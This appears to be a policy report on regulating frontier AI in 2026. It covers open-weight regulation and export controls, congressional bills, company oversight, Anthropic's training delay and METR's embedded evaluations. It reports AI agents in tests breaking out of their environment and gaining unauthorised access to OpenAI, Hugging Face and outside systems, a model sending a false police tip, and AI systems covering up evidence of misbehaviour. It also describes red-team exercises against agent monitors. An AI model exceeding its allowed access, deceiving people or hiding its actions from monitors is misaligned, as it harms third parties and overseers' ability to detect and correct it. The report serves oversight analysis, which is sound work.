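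Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, has also published the opposing case. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* examined what the justices wrote about AI in a decision on social media, and found almost all of them sceptical that using AI tools was protected speech, at least in that context. It expressed doubt that the First Amendment would stop burdensome AI regulation. The comparison with *Bernstein* is weaker because people can read source code and learn from it, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads.

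The free-speech argument is weakest against limits on training, which look like ordinary industrial regulation, and strongest against limits on publishing weights, the step that most needs prior approval. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

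Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out the main ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide within a short fixed period, go to court to prevent a showing, and carry the burden of proof. A court then had to rule promptly.

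Applied to AI, these rules would allow a short hold on publication while officials examined a model and a judge considered the case. They would make it hard to require the developer to prove that publication is safe and to block release if the evidence is inconclusive, which is the approach that best fits irreversible harm. If courts decided that model weights were speech, the government would need good evidence of danger before the hold ran out, so it would have to start testing well before the planned release date.

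The June order does not show that the government could stop such a release in time. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 became public, which was soon enough because Anthropic hosted the model and could disable every copy. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, and people had copied them within six hours as in the earlier example, the order would have come more than two days too late.

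Rozenshtein considers weights the part of a model that fits export controls most naturally, so an order issued before the weights are published might have a stronger legal basis than the one against Fable 5. Once they are published, the regulations' exception for widely disseminated software might also remove them from legal control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

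### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills on these powers, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act, but neither has become law. The Center for American Progress describes both as early attempts to address some of the problems the June order exposed. The Kill Switch Act's explicit shutdown power would be clearer than a strained reading of export law, but officials could use it only after an incident.

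The Center wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model, including an open-weight one, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also calls for milder remedies. In June, for example, officials with such powers could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within a week, or to limit Fable 5's cybersecurity functions while it worked on a fix.

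Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws like California's and New York's. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some of them. If Congress overrode these laws before a federal agency was ready to take over, the government would lose some of the few reports developers now have to make by law.

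The bureau was requesting $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. In reply, Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

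## How company checks and outside evaluators have performed

No American law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, so the people best placed to stop a dangerous step usually work for the developer. Companies have set up committees and written policies to check their own decisions, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The record of these arrangements is short, and most of it comes from the companies.

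### Who inside a company can stop a step

Most leading developers have published a safety framework. Under it, the company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if the model reaches a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. California now requires large developers to publish one, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

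OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can overrule managers by demanding safeguards or halting a release, even one that the company's framework would permit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that keep the committee under the nonprofit that controls the business. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether it had ever held back a release. The committee's power concerns releases, but the OpenAI agents that broke into other systems in 2026 were running in internal training and tests.

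Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct power. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its board. They cannot halt a model themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to halt it or to replace the chief executive. This would be a slow way to stop an imminent release. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

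Chief executives announced the stops that are on public record. Sam Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced a delay to its next training run in November. A chief executive can act within hours, faster than a trust or a regulator, but also answers to investors for revenue and can lift a pause just as quickly.

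Employees have influence but no formal veto. Axios reports that OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that one of them compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Days later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Staff pressure may have contributed, though he gave other reasons, including how fast AI had been advancing since the summer.

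### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Amodei's essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for its weights than it had at the time. No incident prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

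Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, roughly 5 to 7% of the delay's length. The company loses little research time because it can keep running smaller experiments and improving its methods while the big training run waits. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect.

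In the same model, another of Anthropic's steps has a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If it did this throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland estimates, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The waiting period delays every generation of models, while the pretraining delay affects only one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in Lifland's model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

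These medians come from very wide distributions, and Lifland, who favours an international slowdown lasting many years, would judge almost any six-week measure too small. Days of delay are also a poor measure of Anthropic's stated goal. If better security in January stops someone from stealing the new weights, the delay will have prevented an irreversible loss, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. *Certified Safe* and Belfield both recommend putting security in place before the weights exist.

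Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the security improved or whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. This is plausible for a publicly announced pause, but an outsider with access to the company's computing records would be a better check.

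### Evaluators working inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access close to that of an employee, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. About a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Anthropic likened the team to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

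| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Each works within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Each publishes independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Power to stop training, use or release | None | None |

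If METR's staff found that a training run was about to produce something dangerous, they could tell Anthropic's managers and later the public, but they could not order anyone to stop. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a supervisor that can close the bank. The power to order a stop is the largest difference between these evaluators and the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

Outside evaluators' funding leaves them more independent than auditors in most markets. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to publish findings that a developer dislikes.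 Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess.

But METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic chooses its evaluators. In the Gujarat trial, the regulator's side assigned the auditors, and independent engineers repeated some of their readings. Neither developer has announced a similar arrangement. Using METR at both companies lets the same people compare them, but a danger METR does not know how to recognise could go unnoticed at both.

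In short exercises, one or two outsiders had already found weaknesses that AI companies had missed in their own monitoring. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further vulnerabilities. These exercises could not show how many weaknesses remained.

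Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be a more attractive target, and a leak of those secrets could not be undone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

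METR's first large report under close access was about how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

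METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal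 polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

The report matters for oversight because faster research leaves less time for checks. METR's work took eleven weeks. At twice the old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long building and checking take.

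#### What the August report left out

METR also reviewed Anthropic's earlier public statements. In August, Anthropic's risk report said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less confident private version, which METR could read. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

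The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. If the models had already crossed it by 15 July, almost four months passed before Anthropic said so.

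This was METR's second serious criticism. In May it had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR (2026) objected to a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, among other faults. Both times Anthropic published its own judgement first, and METR's followed two to three months later. METR had the right to publish and gave the public a fuller account, which most voluntary arrangements have not done, but its reviews came too late to affect decisions to train or use the models.

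#### What the public could not see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

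There is a serious reason for the secrecy, since a detailed account of how to double the speed of AI research would help every competitor do it, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

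Some readers have drawn strong conclusions from the report anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats it as evidence that AI could soon be improving itself with little human help, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Outsiders cannot test METR's finding against the full evidence. A second evaluator, or a government body such as CAISI, could read the unredacted version and publish only whether it agreed. This would resemble the repeat readings that kept auditors honest in Gujarat, and it would give competitors nothing useful.

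### How long companies took to notice their own incidents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests acted outside their test environment and gained access to parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until after an audit in July. OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public. One early fix failed, and the agents resumed some of the same behaviour within days of the tests restarting. Altman then paused training.

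The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the incident in its first thematic brief, on 21 September. Its 40 members serve independently of any government or company (United Nations, 2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the panel called the incident an early warning of one way humans could lose control. The panel also concluded that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable ones.

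Anthropic searched its evaluation transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

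#### Comparing the delays with the time available

OpenAI took between 31 and 91 days to understand the problem after the first sign of it. The shorter figure applies if the sign appeared on 31 May and the audit succeeded on 1 July, and the longer if the dates were 1 May and 31 July. The full delay was longer than this count if the agents had been active before anyone noticed the traffic. OpenAI then needed more time to decide what to do and do it.

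Suppose an agent had instead posted a dangerous model's weights on a public site, and people around the world had copied them within six hours, as in the earlier example. Even the shortest possible delay, 31 days, would have been 124 times as long as that. OpenAI's delay of 91 days would also have been too long to help the customers of the faulty bookkeeping assistant, who kept their backups for 60 days. Anthropic's two months for the police tip would have been about as long as those backups lasted.

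OpenAI's engineers had seen the traffic but did not recognise what it meant, so more monitoring alone would not have solved the problem. Inspectors at Davis-Besse similarly saw signs of boric acid for years without realising what they meant. Embedded evaluators might help if they can compare signs across several companies and have time to follow up oddities that a busy engineer would leave alone. At Anthropic the failure came earlier, since nobody had searched the transcripts. A daily automated search could have cut the delay to about a day for any behaviour it could recognise.

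Misbehaviour may become harder to detect. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of it, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. A company that relies on an agent's own records to reconstruct what the agent did could take much longer than two months to discover misbehaviour, or never discover it.

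These delays are a weak basis for generalising because they come from a handful of cases at two companies, which mostly found and described the incidents themselves. Companies that search their records and publish the results look worse than companies that do neither. The longest delays are also missing, because an undiscovered incident has no detection date. The typical delay could therefore be longer than the published ones.

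However, the harms were containable. The affected organisations could secure their systems, and a spam filter caught the false tip. A company would probably react faster to signs that someone was copying its weights than to strange traffic from a test or a form on a police website. These cases don't show how much faster, because neither company has disclosed having to stop such a copy in time. To get some idea of the response time, an embedded evaluator could stage a harmless imitation of a theft without warning and measure how many hours passed before someone with authority cut the connection.

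### Volunteering and the law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for acting before the law requires it, on the grounds that good practice spreads between competitors in a "Race to the Top". If a safety practice helps one company attract researchers, its rivals will want the practice too. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them, and reports that those competitors then become much more interested in it. Amodei is an executive with an interest in this conclusion. OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators within about a month of Anthropic's, which is a small piece of evidence for the argument.

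Voluntary access can also start quickly. METR's staff were inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's September essay. By contrast, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it takes effect only in January 2027. Voluntary access also gives evaluators experience that governments lack. METR already gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, although the Commission may count recent work with developers against evaluators when it checks their independence.

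Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Steven Adler is a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards. After the summer's incidents, he told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

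A company can also withdraw what it has volunteered. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped an unconditional pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It reasoned that pausing alone would achieve little while others continued. That argument was defensible, but the change shows that a company may abandon a commitment just when competition makes it hard to keep. Evaluators' access is vulnerable in the same way, because the pressure to narrow it will be greatest when they are about to publish unfavorable findings.

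Amodei proposes legislation so that the public does not have to rely on voluntary measures indefinitely. It would require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports these measures and expects contested judgement calls under any such process, but still thinks it better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

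Until a legislature requires otherwise, AI companies decide how long outside evaluators keep their access. If Anthropic ended METR's access, the EU could demand access for its own experts, but no American regulator could make the company restore METR's.
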